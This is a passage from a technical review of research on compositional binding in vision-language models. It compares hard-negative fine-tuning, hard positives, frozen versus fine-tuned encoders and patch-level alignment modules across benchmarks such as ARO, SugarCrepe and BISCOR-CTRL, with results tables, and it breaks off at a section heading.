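The figures for relations come from the paper's detailed results (its text gives 63% and 81%). They are averages that weight every relation equally, whether it has ten test cases or thousands. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up 65% of the cases, and NegCLIP's accuracy on both was 50%, no better than guessing. If every case counted equally, its accuracy on relations could be at most about 63%.

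NegCLIP improved most on relations such as "eating", where accuracy rose from 57% to 100%, and "wearing", where it rose from 47% to 99%. A reader could choose the right caption for these without the photograph, because grass doesn't eat horses and shirts don't wear people. NegCLIP gained almost nothing on left and right, where both captions are usually equally plausible.

Accuracy fell from 56% to 29% on "behind" and rose from 54% to 75% on "in front of". A preference for captions that name the nearer object first would explain both changes. Fine-tuning on COCO without hard negatives had a similar effect, so the preference probably comes from how people write captions.

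### Choosing the right caption without the picture

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, tested the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that can't process images, on ARO. They had it choose the caption whose words were easiest to predict from the words before them. GPT-2 scored 85% on relations, 77% on attributes, and 95% and 96% on the two word-order tests, beating NegCLIP's published scores on all four.

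This proves that ARO can be solved from text, but not that NegCLIP solves it that way. Wu and colleagues therefore selected the attribute cases in which the true caption was the less predictable one, according to an average of three larger language models. These made up about 15% of the total. On all the attribute cases, their version of NegCLIP scored 74.9% and CLIP fine-tuned without hard negatives scored 63.2%. On the selected cases, the scores were 61.7% and 60.4%, so the gain from hard negatives shrank from 11.7 points to about 1 point. Faulty labels can't explain the smaller gain, because one version of BLIP scored 88% on the same cases.

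Wu and colleagues conclude that the hard negatives taught the model only what likely captions look like. This is probably too strong. In the selected cases, the likelier caption is the wrong one, so a model that had learned only to prefer likely captions should have done worse than before. NegCLIP's accuracy held steady, which suggests that it also got somewhat better at using the image.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found the same weakness in several benchmarks. They used two text-only models, one that rates a sentence's plausibility and one that checks its grammar. On nine of ten existing tasks, at least one of these beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP. Some of the wrong captions were gibberish, such as "Right has word another word."

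They built a replacement test, SugarCrepe, with 7,512 cases. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions that were fluent and made sense, and people removed any that happened to fit the image. A program then balanced the set. For every case in which the right caption was more plausible, it kept one in which the wrong caption was more plausible by about the same amount. It did the same for grammar. The two blind models then scored about 50%.

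To compare SugarCrepe with the older benchmarks, Hsieh and colleagues also generated hard negatives by the old rules from the same COCO captions:

| Model | Swaps, old rules | Swaps, SugarCrepe | Replacements, old rules | Replacements, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP fine-tuned without hard negatives | 68.8% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 84.8% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with hard negatives of the same type | 94.5% | 76.2% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
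| Humans | 100% | 99.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% |

The benefit of hard negatives fell from 25.7 points to 5.4 on swaps, and from 17.5 to 3.5 on replacements, where one word changes. Larger models didn't solve the problem either. The largest CLIP model in the study, with 2.5 billion weights, scored 62% when the captions had two objects swapped, while one with 151 million scored 61%.

Balancing removes only the cues that someone has thought to measure. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) continued the work on biases in these benchmarks.

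### Captions that are reworded but still right

All these tests ask whether a model rejects wrong captions. A model could pass by giving a low score to any caption that someone had edited, even if the edit left the meaning unchanged. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this by adding hard positives. One of their examples is a picture with the caption "brown grass":

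| Caption | CLIP | Fine-tuned on hard negatives | Fine-tuned on hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown grass (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass (hard negative) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass (hard positive) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP wrongly scores "blue grass" above "brown grass". Fine-tuning on hard negatives corrects this mistake, and an ordinary test would record an improvement. But the fine-tuned model gives "chestnut grass" the lowest score of the three, although it is a fair description of the picture and CLIP had scored it highest. The score for the original caption also dropped, from 0.236 to 0.152. These changes could cause problems for developers who use the scores to filter training data and judge generated images.

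The full test has 56,191 images and 112,382 edited captions, with one hard negative and one hard positive per image. For 28,748 of the images, the edits are swaps based on ARO's attribute test. For example, the hard positive for "the crouched cat and the open door" is "the open door and the crouched cat". For the other 27,443, the edits are replacements. Kamath and colleagues wrote a substitute for each of 14 relations and 24 attributes, such as "grasping" for "holding". On a sample of 200 images, people ranked the captions correctly about 99% of the time.

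A model passes a case if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues compared this three-caption accuracy with the usual two-caption accuracy, which leaves out the hard positive, for CLIP and seven fine-tuned versions of it:

| Model | Replacements, two captions | Replacements, three captions | Swaps, two captions | Swaps, three captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
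| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| CREPE-Swap | 63.5% | 50.4% | 70.6% | 56.7% |
| CREPE-Replace | 73.7% | 53.9% | 71.1% | 57.7% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 72.4% | 61.6% |
| SVLC+Pos | 64.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| DAC-SAM | 86.9% | 55.9% | 69.5% | 56.5% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

The abstract gives CLIP's drop as 12.9% and the introduction gives it as 14.9%, both meaning percentage points. The figures are consistent because CLIP dropped by 14.9 points on replacements and 10.9 on swaps, which average 12.9. The largest drop in the paper, 38.7 points, is DAC-LLM's on replacements alone, so the fair comparison is with CLIP's 14.9. On swaps, DAC-LLM and CLIP both dropped by 10.9 points.

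The drops also make fine-tuning look worse than it was. Adding a second condition lowers any model's score, even if the model is guessing, and a model that starts with a higher score can lose more points. In three-caption accuracy, five of the seven fine-tuned models still beat CLIP on replacements, and six did on swaps. But the largest improvements mostly disappeared. DAC-LLM was 26 points better than CLIP at rejecting wrong replacements, but only 2 points better once it also had to accept correct ones.

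### The rule that any edit makes a caption wrong

In fine-tuning data with only hard negatives, every edited caption is wrong, just as every red shape is a circle in a training set of red circles and blue squares. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning that any edit makes a caption wrong, which Kamath and colleagues call "perturbation detection". The text encoder processes each caption separately, so it has to detect an edit without access to the original, presumably from unusual wording such as "chestnut grass". If so, this is the same kind of cue that Wu and colleagues found in NegCLIP.

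DAC-LLM's scores fit this explanation. On replacements, its average score was 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the hard negatives and 0.131 for the hard positives. CLIP's averages were 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229.

The evidence is weaker for other models. Kamath and colleagues also measure brittleness, the share of cases in which the wrong caption ranks between the two correct ones. They write that fine-tuning increased brittleness in almost all cases, but in their table it rose in 10 of 14. They also argue that the rule carries over from one type of edit to another. Models trained on replacements had an average brittleness of 23.2% on swaps, slightly more than CLIP's 21.7%. But models trained on swaps averaged 20.7% on replacements, less than CLIP's 23.2%.

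Kamath and colleagues added hard positives to the training data so that an edited caption was no longer always a wrong one. They used a language model, Llama 2, to reword each of 591,753 COCO captions without changing its meaning. The originals, the hard positives and an equal number of hard negatives came to 1,775,259 captions in total.

| Fine-tuning data | Replacements, three captions | Brittleness | Swaps, three captions | Brittleness |
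|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 46.8% | 23.2% | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| Hard negatives only | 55.7% | 21.0% | 60.5% | 25.1% |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 58.0% | 16.9% | 61.1% | 22.9% |
| Both, but only swaps | 51.6% | 18.6% | 61.9% | 21.2% |
| Both, but only replacements | 59.0% | 17.8% | 55.6% | 26.5% |

The hard positives raised three-caption accuracy by 2.3 points on replacements and 0.6 on swaps, and reduced brittleness on both. They also lowered two-caption accuracy on replacements from 73.9% to 69.0%, which would make sense if part of the higher score came from rejecting every edit. Training on hard positives without hard negatives gave three-caption accuracy of only 49.8% on replacements and 51.2% on swaps. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this model learned the opposite rule, that edits never change the meaning.

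The improvement did not transfer well between types of edit. A model trained only on swaps scored 51.6% on replacements, and one trained only on replacements scored 55.6% on swaps. Both did worse than the model trained on hard negatives of both types and no hard positives. This may be partly because neither model was trained on the other type of hard negative, but a model that had learned to compare meanings should have needed less training on the second type. These models seem to have learned which particular edits are harmless, so developers would need hard positives for every kind of rewording they care about.

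The rewording also has to be small. SVLC+Pos adds free paraphrases to SVLC's training data, which left three-caption accuracy almost unchanged on replacements and lowered it by 16 points on swaps. A paraphrase that changes the whole sentence gives the model little information about what a single word contributes.

Kamath and colleagues tested only CLIP-type models. Developers also fine-tune multimodal language models on answers that are almost right, which a later section covers.

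### The cost to classification

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that NegCLIP did not lose substantial accuracy on standard tasks. *Long Story Short* (Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) found larger losses in other models trained for composition. It measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs, and also used SugarCrepe++, which extends SugarCrepe with reworded correct captions.

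| Model | ImageNet | SugarCrepe++ | ARO word order (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.1% | 53.3% | 47.3% |
| NegCLIP | 61.0% | 63.7% | 82.5% |
| DCI | 53.3% | 51.3% | 88.6% |
| DAC-LLM | 51.1% | 44.0% | 94.5% |
| CE-CLIP | 50.0% | 56.3% | 71.9% |
| LSS | 60.8% | 61.8% | 37.7% |

All five fine-tuned models classify photographs less accurately than CLIP. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because the models trained on long or relational captions, while the ImageNet test uses short prompts such as "a photo of a dog". The loss doesn't seem to come from better composition, since NegCLIP gained the most on SugarCrepe++ and lost only 2.1 points on ImageNet, while DAC-LLM lost 12 points on ImageNet and also did worse than CLIP on SugarCrepe++. Fine-tuning can also do more general damage. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* reports that some models collapsed after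 training on artificial captions with negation, and associated queries with unrelated images.

NegCLIP's result on SugarCrepe++ is the best evidence that models learn more than a text cue from hard negatives, because this test requires a model to accept reworded captions. In the subset with swapped attributes, its accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 39.1% for CLIP. A high ARO score, however, gives little information about a model. DAC-LLM has the highest word-order score in the table and the lowest score on SugarCrepe++.

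LSS shows the reverse pattern. Salazar and colleagues trained it themselves by fine-tuning CLIP on 1.2 million images with long, detailed captions and no hard negatives. It came close to NegCLIP on SugarCrepe++ but did worse than plain CLIP on ARO's word-order test. Training without edited captions doesn't push a model to learn what they look like. Long captions may also make it harder to match images to captions using only a list of objects, although the study didn't test this.

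Salazar and colleagues attribute the failures of DAC and DCI to poor artificial captions and to LoRA, which changes too little of the model. NegCLIP and LSS updated all the weights, but the four models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't separate the causes. Which weights to change also depends on where the information about binding gets lost. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP ignores structure when it compares images with texts, but not within images or texts alone. The next section covers retraining the encoder and retraining only the link between image and text.

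### Better retrieval without better binding

NegCLIP also improved at finding the right caption for a photograph, but *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (Guo and Wray, 2026) gives a reason for caution about concluding that it understood the captions better. Guo and Wray tested EgoVLPv2, a model that matches first-person videos with short descriptions such as "cut onion". They used kitchen videos and counted how often each verb, noun and verb-noun pair had occurred in the model's pretraining data.

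When the model searched for videos matching a description, its mean average precision (a measure of how high the right results rank, out of 100) was 24.3 for verb-noun pairs it had seen in pretraining. For new pairs of familiar words it was 14.9, about the same as the 15.0 for descriptions with an unfamiliar verb or noun. Having seen both words separately apparently gave the model no advantage, though the last two groups had only 713 and 307 queries.

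Guo and Wray then measured how much higher the model scored the correct description than one with a different noun ("cut tomato") or a different verb ("wash onion"). Before further training, this margin was 0.222 for nouns and 0.092 for verbs. They trained small added layers for the kitchen videos and left the original encoders frozen. Average retrieval precision rose from 26.7 to 32.0, but the noun margin fell to 0.054 and the verb margin to 0.078. Adding hard negatives with the wrong verb raised precision to 33.3 and brought the verb margin back to 0.091, but the noun margin recovered only to 0.079.

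Smaller margins don't necessarily mean more mistakes, because the added layers may have compressed all the scores. The test is also only a loose measure of binding, because if there is no tomato in the video, a model can reject "cut tomato" without linking the cutting to the onion.

In their last experiment, which doesn't depend on the size of the margins, Guo and Wray trained a small network to adjust each description's score according to how common its verb, noun and pair had been in pretraining. With this adjustment, the same trained model's precision at finding descriptions for videos was 33.7, up from 32.9 without it, while both margins stayed practically the same. When they shuffled the frequencies among the descriptions, precision fell to 32.6. The whole gain came from familiar pairs, on which precision rose from 33.9 to 35.0. On new pairs of familiar words, it fell from 26.1 to 24.5.

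## Retraining the encoder or only the link between image and text

Fine-tuning on hard negatives changes CLIP's encoders, which makes sense if the encoders never learned which word goes with which object. But a model can also fail when its image encoder has the necessary information and the later steps don't use it. In that case, retraining the encoder is unnecessary and can do harm.

### How fine-tuning can damage a good encoder

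Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image encoder to a new classification task. Both add a new readout, but full fine-tuning trains all the weights, while the other method freezes the encoder and trains only the readout. They compared the methods on ten out-of-distribution tests. In one, a model trained on satellite images from North America had to classify images from Africa and Europe. In another, a model learned to recognise bears from images of black bears and sloth bears and was tested on brown bears and polar bears.

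| Method | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the readout | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the readout first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better than the frozen encoder on familiar data but about 7 points worse on the ten out-of-distribution tests. It beat the frozen encoder on only two of those tests, both of which closely replicate the training data.

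To explain this, Kumar and colleagues analysed a simplified network with the output v·(Bx), where the matrix B is the encoder and v is the readout. The damage happens as follows:

1. Training starts with a good encoder and a readout that is random or zero. The readout is far from where it needs to be, so the errors are large.
2. Gradient descent changes v and B together. In this network the two changes are tied, so v can't move a long way unless B moves too.
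3. For a training input x with the correct answer y, the change to B is proportional to v(y − v·Bx)xᵀ. Multiplying this by any vector perpendicular to x gives zero. The encoder therefore changes only in directions that the training data cover.
4. Training ends when v fits the altered encoding of the training inputs. In the other directions the encoding is still the old one, and v no longer fits it.

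Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. The encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the readout multiplies this by v. Initially, b₁ = b₂ = 1 and v = 0. In every training example, x₂ is 0. Training only the readout gives v = 1, which is correct for all inputs. Training the encoder and readout together in very small steps leaves b₂ at 1 and ends with b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The product of b₁ and v is 1, so the network is correct on the training examples, but for the new input (0, 1) it outputs about 0.79 instead of 1.

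If v is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, there is no error left and the encoder does not change. Training the readout first is based on this idea, and it gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of test. The proof that it works covers only a perfect encoder, which needs no correction, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental.

Stopping earlier does not solve the problem. In the simplified network, full fine-tuning does worse than freezing the encoder at every point in training. Kumar and colleagues chose each method's learning rate and stopping point using the OOD test itself, and full fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the frozen encoder.

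They also measured how far the encoder's vectors moved on the animal dataset. Full fine-tuning moved the vectors of familiar kinds of animal by 0.0188 on average and those of new kinds by 0.0167. The theory predicts that familiar kinds move more, but the difference is small, probably because a deep network uses the same weights for all its inputs. Training the readout first reduced both distances to about 0.001, which is much stronger support for the remedy.

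The result depends on a good encoder and a large shift in the data. With an encoder from an older pretraining method, full fine-tuning could be better even on the OOD test. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a talk on this research, more broadly recommended tuning only selected parts of a model, such as the readout, the embedding layers or a prefix (trainable vectors placed before the input). LLaVA's training is ordered similarly to the readout-first method, with the new connecting layer trained alone before the language model is updated.

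The theory applies less directly to fine-tuning CLIP on captions. In the theory, a random readout causes most of the harm, but CLIP's readout comes from its text encoder, which is already trained when fine-tuning starts. Feature distortion could still contribute to the lower ImageNet accuracy of models such as DAC-LLM.

### Comparing patches with words

In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) argue that much of CLIP's difficulty with binding comes from comparing one pooled vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption, and less of it from the encoders.

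The four-place code for red, blue, circle and square shows what a local comparison can add. For a red circle and a blue square, the pooled vector is the same as with the colours swapped, so it can't favour the correct caption. But one patch of the picture has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0) and another has (0, 1, 0, 1). Now compare each phrase with each patch by taking the dot product of their vectors:

| Phrase | Patch with the red circle | Patch with the blue square | Best match |
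|---|---|---|---|
| "red circle" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "blue square" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "blue circle" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "red square" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct caption has an average best match of 2, and the swapped one has an average of 1. The scores differ because each patch still keeps a colour together with a shape. The text side also has to keep "red" with "circle".

Miranda and colleagues built a test called BISCOR-CTRL from computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Each case has two scenes and two captions, such as "A large cube and a small cylinder" and the same caption with the sizes swapped. A model passes only if both correct pairs score higher than both wrong pairs, which would happen by chance in 16.7% of cases. CLIP passed 1.4%. A model fails whenever it scores the same caption higher for both scenes, so a result this far below chance doesn't mean that it has learned the bindings backwards.

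In their first experiment, Miranda and colleagues cut each scene into up to 270 overlapping crops and split the caption into phrases. They scored each phrase against its best-matching crop and averaged the results. Without any further training, CLIP's score rose to 24.9%, and Perception Encoder (PE), a newer CLIP-type model, rose from 8.5% to 44.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that the pretrained vectors contain information that the usual comparison doesn't use. The experiment is only indirect evidence for that, because the encoder processes each crop as a new picture and has nothing to bind when a crop contains only one object.

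The second experiment is a better test because it uses the patch vectors from a single pass over the whole image. Miranda and colleagues froze both encoders and trained a small transformer that takes the patch vectors and the word vectors together and outputs a matching score. For CLIP, this alignment module has 13.3 million weights, 8.8% as many as CLIP itself. For comparison, they trained the same module on the pooled vectors alone, and they separately fine-tuned both encoders with the usual cosine comparison. All the results below come from training on COCO without hard negatives. BiVLC, like BISCOR-CTRL, has two images and two captions per case, but it is based on COCO photographs.

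| Model | SugarCrepe | BiVLC | BISCOR-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.0% | 36.8% | 1.4% |
| CLIP, encoders fine-tuned | 81.0% | 47.5% | 1.4% |
| CLIP with module, pooled vectors | 73.2% | 38.4% | 1.2% |
| CLIP with module, local vectors | 80.9% | 45.7% | 15.1% |
| PE | 84.4% | 41.5% | 8.5% |
| PE, encoders fine-tuned | 85.7% | 56.3% | 8.3% |
| PE with module, pooled vectors | 78.0% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
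| PE with module, local vectors | 84.4% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

On the two tests based on COCO, the module with local vectors did about as well as full fine-tuning or slightly worse. On BISCOR-CTRL it was far ahead. Its 15.1% with CLIP is still below chance, however, and the averages hide large differences between the four kinds of swap:

| Model | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity |
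|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with crops | 76.5% | 4.7% | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| CLIP with module, local vectors | 49.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| PE with crops | 91.3% | 16.9% | 55.5% | 15.3% |
| PE with module, local vectors | 72.4% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 12.1% |

The module clearly learned to bind colours. For the other properties, CLIP stayed below chance and PE was close to it. The crops probably failed on size because the program enlarged them all to the same dimensions, which makes a small cube look much like a large one. The result for material is harder to explain. PE did well on material with crops, so its encoder can recognise materials, but a module trained on COCO didn't learn to use that information. Perhaps COCO captions mention colours much more often than materials.

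Hard negatives had the same mixed effect as in CLIP fine-tuning. Training on a dataset that adds generated wrong captions and images raised the CLIP module's score to 86.3% on SugarCrepe and 61.3% on BiVLC, but lowered it to 13.2% on BISCOR-CTRL. For PE, the BISCOR-CTRL score fell from 30.0% to 24.0%. NegCLIP, which uses pooled vectors, scored 1.8% on the same benchmark.

Access to the local vectors made the difference. The module with pooled vectors failed even though its encoders were also frozen, so the study doesn't show that freezing them helped. Miranda and colleagues did not test a module trained together with the encoders, which might do even better.

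The module also makes searching slower, because it has to process every image together with every query. CLIP can encode a million images once, store the vectors and compare each new query with them.

### A connecting layer that has never seen a zebra

CLIP's two encoders are trained together, but a multimodal language model may join an image encoder and a language model that were trained separately, so its connecting layer has to translate between them. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, asked whether this layer learns a general translation or one that works only for the concepts in its training data.

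Gideoni and colleagues chose concepts that both halves of the model had already learned, such as zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. The image encoders had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which include all of these, and the language model could answer written questions about them, such as "What is a zebra?" They then removed the concepts from the image-text pairs used to join the two halves. They deleted every pair whose text named one of the concepts, and used CLIP to find and delete images that seemed to show one. This removed at most 9% of the data. The test used about 100 photographs of each concept.

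Two of the three systems were small, with a frozen image encoder and a frozen GPT-2, and trained only linear layers on COCO. One wrote captions, and the other chose among 1,000 written labels. The third was a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. Its second stage of training also applied LoRA to the language model, so training changed more than the connecting layer.

| System | Trained without the concepts | Trained on all the data |
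|---|---|---|
| Small, choosing a label | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small, writing captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA, seven billion weights | 21.5% | 87.3% |

More complex connecting layers didn't help much. The small captioning system detected 2.0% of the missing concepts with a two-layer network and 2.2% with an attention block.

Gideoni and colleagues suggest that a connecting layer can work like a lookup table, with no entry for concepts it was not trained on. They contrast this with a linear map trained on pairs of English and Spanish word vectors, which is known to translate words outside its training data because the vectors are arranged similarly in both languages. For images and text, they prove that a linear map from every concept's image vector to its text vector exists if and only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the corresponding text vectors.

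Suppose, for example, that v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes). A linear map that has learned "horse" and "stripes" must send the zebra to w(horse) + w(stripes). If the text vectors have the same relation, this sum equals w(zebra), and the map is correct for a concept it was not trained on. Otherwise, it sends the zebra to the wrong vector. The theorem also shows how a map can simply memorise its training pairs. If the image vectors of the training concepts are linearly independent, some linear map will fit them whatever the text vectors are, so the fit is no evidence that the map will work for a new concept.

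Gideoni and colleagues tested whether images and text share such relations using 15,455 analogies of the type "king is to queen as man is to woman". They took the vector for "queen", subtracted "king", added "man", and checked whether "woman" was among the ten nearest concepts. Text models succeeded on more than 75% of the analogies, and image models on fewer than 45%. Many of the analogies involve countries and cities, which are hard to recognise from an average of a few photographs. This makes the comparison rather unfair, and we can infer little from it about concepts such as zebras.

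The mistakes in the LLaVA experiment suggest that the layer does better than a lookup table of whole concepts. The model described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". The layer conveyed the stripes and the general type of animal, but the language model didn't identify a zebra, even though it had learned from text which animal has black and white stripes. In other pictures of the missing concepts, the model described an umbrella as a kite and bananas as oranges. It may have learned to answer with objects mentioned in its training captions, as CLIP did when it assigned new sketches to classes it had seen sketched.

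The 21.5% for LLaVA might mean that larger models can partly translate new concepts, or that some examples slipped through the filter. Gideoni and colleagues at first forgot to remove the spelling "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 pairs left in made the model detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter roughly halved the accuracy, which also suggests that examples had slipped through. Guessing from context, such as mentioning a toothbrush in any bathroom, is a less likely explanation, because the models still scored 19.6% when they had to name only the main object in a few words.

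All the models trained without the concepts used encoders that had learned only from images and class labels. LLaVA normally uses CLIP's encoder, whose training has already brought pictures of zebras close to the word "zebra", so the failure could be milder in ordinary multimodal models. In a separate experiment with 37 versions of LLaVA, those whose image encoder arranged concepts more as the language model does did better on four tests of known visual weaknesses. This is only a correlation, and Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that better alignment would remove the failures.

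### When fine-tuning carries over to another task

A connecting layer can also pass on the right information to a language model that doesn't use it. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, looked for this using Bongard problems, which are visual puzzles. The model sees six pictures that follow a rule, such as "a person is jumping on a motorcycle", and six that don't. It then decides whether a thirteenth follows the rule.

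The linear separability ceiling measures what the encoder provides. It is the accuracy achieved by averaging the encoder's vectors for the six positive pictures and for the six negative ones, then assigning the new picture to the nearer average. Despite its name, a model can beat this ceiling by combining the pictures in a more complex way, but most didn't. Phi-3.5, a model with 4.2 billion weights, scored 59.0% on a dataset called OpenWorld, where the ceiling for its own encoder was 84.0%. Some of this gap came from the prompt, since arranging the pictures differently raised Phi-3.5's score to 79.4%.

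Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the score to 92.2%. Adapting only the language model gave 92.4%, so changing the encoder added nothing, and the other models and datasets showed the same pattern. In another experiment, Vompa and colleagues left all of Phi's weights unchanged and trained 100 extra vectors placed after the pictures. A language model processes its input from left to right, so these vectors couldn't affect how it represented the pictures. Its score still rose to 94.2%, so the encoder clearly wasn't the problem on this dataset.

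The second dataset, HOI, covers relations between people and objects. On this dataset, the extra vectors brought Phi to only 63.2%, below the averaging method's 71.9%, while LoRA reached 78.6%. Accuracy was about the same for objects and actions absent from the fine-tuning data. This differs sharply from the zebra experiment, but a Bongard problem only requires the model to compare pictures, not to name what they show.

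Vompa and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on Winoground, where a model must match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Only training on HOI led to substantial gains. They did this training in two ways, once with the ordinary loss for predicting the next word and once with an added loss that pulled each picture's vector towards the average of its group.

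| Model | Before | HOI, ordinary loss | HOI, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 16.75% | 18.25% | 29.25% |
| Pixtral 12B | 28.75% | 43.50% | 54.75% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.25% | 5.75% | 12.25% |

They conclude that skill at judging relations transfers to Winoground, which also depends on relations, but that skill at comparing single concepts doesn't. But HOI provided 4,000 training puzzles and OpenWorld only 500, so the extra training might explain some of the difference. Guessing would give 25% under the usual scoring, so Pixtral is the only model with a large gain above chance.

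The same training made Phi worse at other tasks. On A-OKVQA, a set of picture questions that require general knowledge, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 64.7% with the ordinary loss and to 55.7% with the added one. Training had improved Phi at the HOI puzzles, but when Vompa and colleagues turned these into multiple-choice questions about a single picture, training lowered its accuracy from 78.9% to 67.6% and 54.5% respectively. Transfer seems to depend on the form of the task as well as on its subject.

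### When a frozen encoder is enough

A frozen encoder beat a fine-tuned one in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, but the small systems in the zebra experiment failed even with frozen encoders. These results are compatible because the tests differed. In the Kumar experiments, a readout trained to recognise bears had to recognise other bears, so the pictures changed but the possible answers stayed the same. A good encoder gives the new bears vectors similar to those of the familiar ones, so the old readout still works. In the zebra experiment, the connecting layer had to produce an answer that none of its training pairs contained. Freezing the encoder preserved its information about zebras but didn't train the connecting layer to pass that information on.

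The alignment module falls between these cases. It learned to match colours with objects by training on COCO, and this ability carried over to artificial scenes. The same kind of module scored twice as high with PE as with CLIP, so the encoder also mattered.

A developer can test whether the encoder is the obstacle by training a readout on its frozen vectors, with examples of every combination. If the readout can't tell a red square from a red circle, a new linear link won't either, although a more complex one might. If the readout can, the vectors contain the information, but a link trained on only some combinations may still fail on the rest, as in the 2025 experiments by Uselis and colleagues.

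None of the four studies tested this case directly. Gideoni and colleagues removed whole concepts from the paired data, and Miranda and colleagues did not control which combinations of colour and shape their models had already seen. A direct test would remove only certain combinations, such as red squares, from the link's training data and then compare a frozen encoder with a fine-tuned one.

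## Fine-tuning multimodal language models on answers that are almost right

Hard negatives taught CLIP-type models, in part, to recognise edited captions. Developers also use hard negatives to fine-tune multimodal language models, which can often guess a likely answer from the text alone. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) investigates what these models learn from it. The study is a single-author preprint on fairly small models, but its controls separate explanations that can't be distinguished by accuracy alone.

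### Answering without the picture

Chodavarapu built the CompHall benchmark by generating 2,860 questions from the annotations of photographs. The questions are about spatial relations, colours, counting, and part-whole relations (which include who is wearing what). Each question has three options, so guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. One wrong option is close to the correct answer and the other is further off. If a person is to the right of a car, for example, the wrong options might be "left of" and "above". The training set contains 1,996 questions and the test set 423, with no photographs in common.

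The study covers LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT (a later version that processes the picture in tiles at several resolutions) and Idefics2, which has a different image encoder, connecting layer and language model. For the blind evaluation, Chodavarapu replaced every picture with a uniform grey one. Before any fine-tuning, the models scored as follows with the real picture and with the grey one:

| Question type | LLaVA-1.5, real / grey | LLaVA-NeXT, real / grey | Idefics2, real / grey |
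|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 28.4% / 31.8% | 42.6% / 33.8% | 41.9% / 39.9% |
| Colour | 56.2% / 34.3% | 79.0% / 40.0% | 77.1% / 54.3% |
| Counting | 30.9% / 28.8% | 38.1% / 24.5% | 37.4% / 25.9% |
| Part-whole | 67.0% / 65.6% | 79.8% / 78.2% | 87.8% / 90.0% |

The picture helped a lot with colours and hardly at all with part-whole questions. The original test set had only 31 part-whole questions, so the part-whole row comes from 500 extra ones. Six models, three of them newer, answered 66–95% of these correctly without the picture. Models can rule out the wrong options from the text alone, because an option may describe something impossible, such as the pants wearing the man.

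With a different wording of the prompt, all six models scored higher on the grey image than on the real one. LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.2% on the grey image and 83.2% on the real one. This may be because the other wrong option names something in the scene, as in "The man is wearing the wii remote". A model may rate this statement as more plausible when the image shows the remote than when it is only grey.

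Other benchmarks share this problem with CompHall. In *MMGist* (2026), five models received only the text of questions from existing benchmarks and still scored 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. Text-only models could also exploit older caption tests, so *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) checks that its wrong captions are no less predictable than the right ones.

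A blind score can also mislead. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. But if five models guess independently on a yes/no question, at least one will be right 97% of the time, and the paper warns that its yes/no and multiple-choice counts mean little. One of the five, GPT-5.5, gave an empty reply to 79% of the blind questions.

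Blind accuracy can also be too low to be informative. On counting questions from another benchmark, Chodavarapu's models often answered "0" when given a blank image, though "0" is almost never correct for those questions. Their blind accuracy was 1–22%, below the 23% expected from guessing, but this doesn't show that the questions contain no text cues.

### A loss that mostly scored placeholders

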